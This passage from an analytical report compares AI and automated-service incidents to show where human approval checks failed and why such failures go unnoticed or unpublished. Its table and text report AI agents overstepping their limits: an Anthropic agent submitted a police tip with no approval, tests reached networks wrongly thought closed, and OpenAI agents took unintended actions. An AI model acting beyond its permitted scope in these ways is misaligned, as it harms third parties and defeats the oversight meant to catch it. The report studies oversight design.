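| Police tip | Written limits on the agent | Missing: no reported approval before submission | Anthropic, after 72 days | Probably, if it included outsiders |
| Test network | A closed network | Missing: no effective check that it was closed | Anthropic, after about seven months for the January incident | Probably not |
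| Air Canada | Employees review refund claims | Late, and the employee did not put things right | The customer, within about 12 weeks | Probably the mismatch; less likely the lack of authority |
| Waymo | Remote employees confirm some choices | Overloaded | People on the street, the same day | Only with figures for a power cut |
| Utah | Doctors review early renewals | Removed on purpose | The state announced it beforehand | Yes, if it gave the limit of 250 |

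More staff would have shortened Waymo's queue, but staff following the same refund policy would not have helped Moffatt. An approval step might have stopped the police tip, but it would not have helped where everyone believed the network was closed.

People noticed problems much sooner when the service stopped. Waymo's vehicles blocked the road, so people knew at once. Air Canada's chatbot and Anthropic's tests kept running, and the errors went unnoticed for weeks or months. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the earlier example of an agent that waits ten minutes for approval and then carries on. A designer who wants people to notice a missing check should consider making the service stop when the check is missing, wherever stopping is safe.

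### Hindsight

The right-hand column of the table is somewhat suspect, because a gap on a blueprint is easy to find once you know what went wrong. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated the general problem in 1975. He gave people descriptions of historical events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, and told some of them how the events had ended. Those who were told an outcome rated it as more likely than other people did, and believed they would have done so without being told.

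In the same way, "submits the form" stands out in the blueprint of the police tip because the form turned out to matter. A mapper in early July would have seen an agent that could click links, type in search boxes, download files and do much else on an unlimited number of websites. If the mapper had marked 40 possible gaps, with the form 27th, Anthropic might reasonably have dealt with others first.

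A fairer test would hide the outcome from the teams drawing the blueprints. Researchers could collect the plans for 20 tests or services as they stood beforehand, including five that later had an incident, and remove anything that revealed which five. Teams would draw a blueprint of each and mark its three most worrying handoffs. The researchers would then count how often the marked handoffs included the one that failed, and how many handoffs the teams marked in the 15 cases without a known incident. The second count matters because a team that marks every handoff will always appear to have predicted the failure.

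### Which incidents become public

Published incidents are also an unrepresentative sample of what goes wrong. Most of the AI incidents here came from evaluations, partly because companies keep the transcripts and repeat the tests. Anthropic runs a single evaluation task hundreds or thousands of times, according to Park's summary, so even rare behaviour eventually appears. A customer who runs an agent once and gets a plausible result is much less likely to notice the same behaviour.

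Companies also find more incidents when they look harder. Anthropic found its fourth cybersecurity incident after its first review had apparently finished. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* (2026), OpenAI has alerted more than 100 groups to unintended activity by its agents and is searching roughly 50 petabytes of data to learn how much there was. These figures do not show that the two companies oversee their agents worse than others do, because a company that never searched its transcripts would have nothing to report.

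Anthropic's disclosures in its October report also brought critical headlines and a warning from the Trump administration that AI companies should secure their systems. Google did not disclose an incident in a May test of its Gemini model until the *Wall Street Journal* approached it, Bot Mutiny reports. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing, but it chose what to include, and it withheld names and details to protect the affected organisations and at their request. Outsiders therefore cannot draw blueprints of most of the October cases. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a group that works on AI oversight, welcomed the disclosure but argued that it showed the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification".

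Some well-known services have too few public details to trace. Klarna, a payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in the first month. In May 2025 its chief executive said that the company had given too much weight to cost, which had lowered quality, and that it was recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. The handoff from the assistant to human staff seems to have become too weak, but a blueprint of the failure would be mostly guesswork because the announcements do not show which customers failed to reach a person, how long the problem lasted or who noticed it.

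Successful checks are even harder to find in public records. Citizens Advice, a British charity, tried out an assistant called Caddy that drafts answers for its advisers. Out of the client's sight, a supervisor approved each answer before the adviser used it. If a supervisor corrected a wrong answer about someone's benefits, the client received good advice and no news story followed. To judge how often such checks succeed, the charity would have to count the corrections and have someone independently recheck a sample of approved answers.
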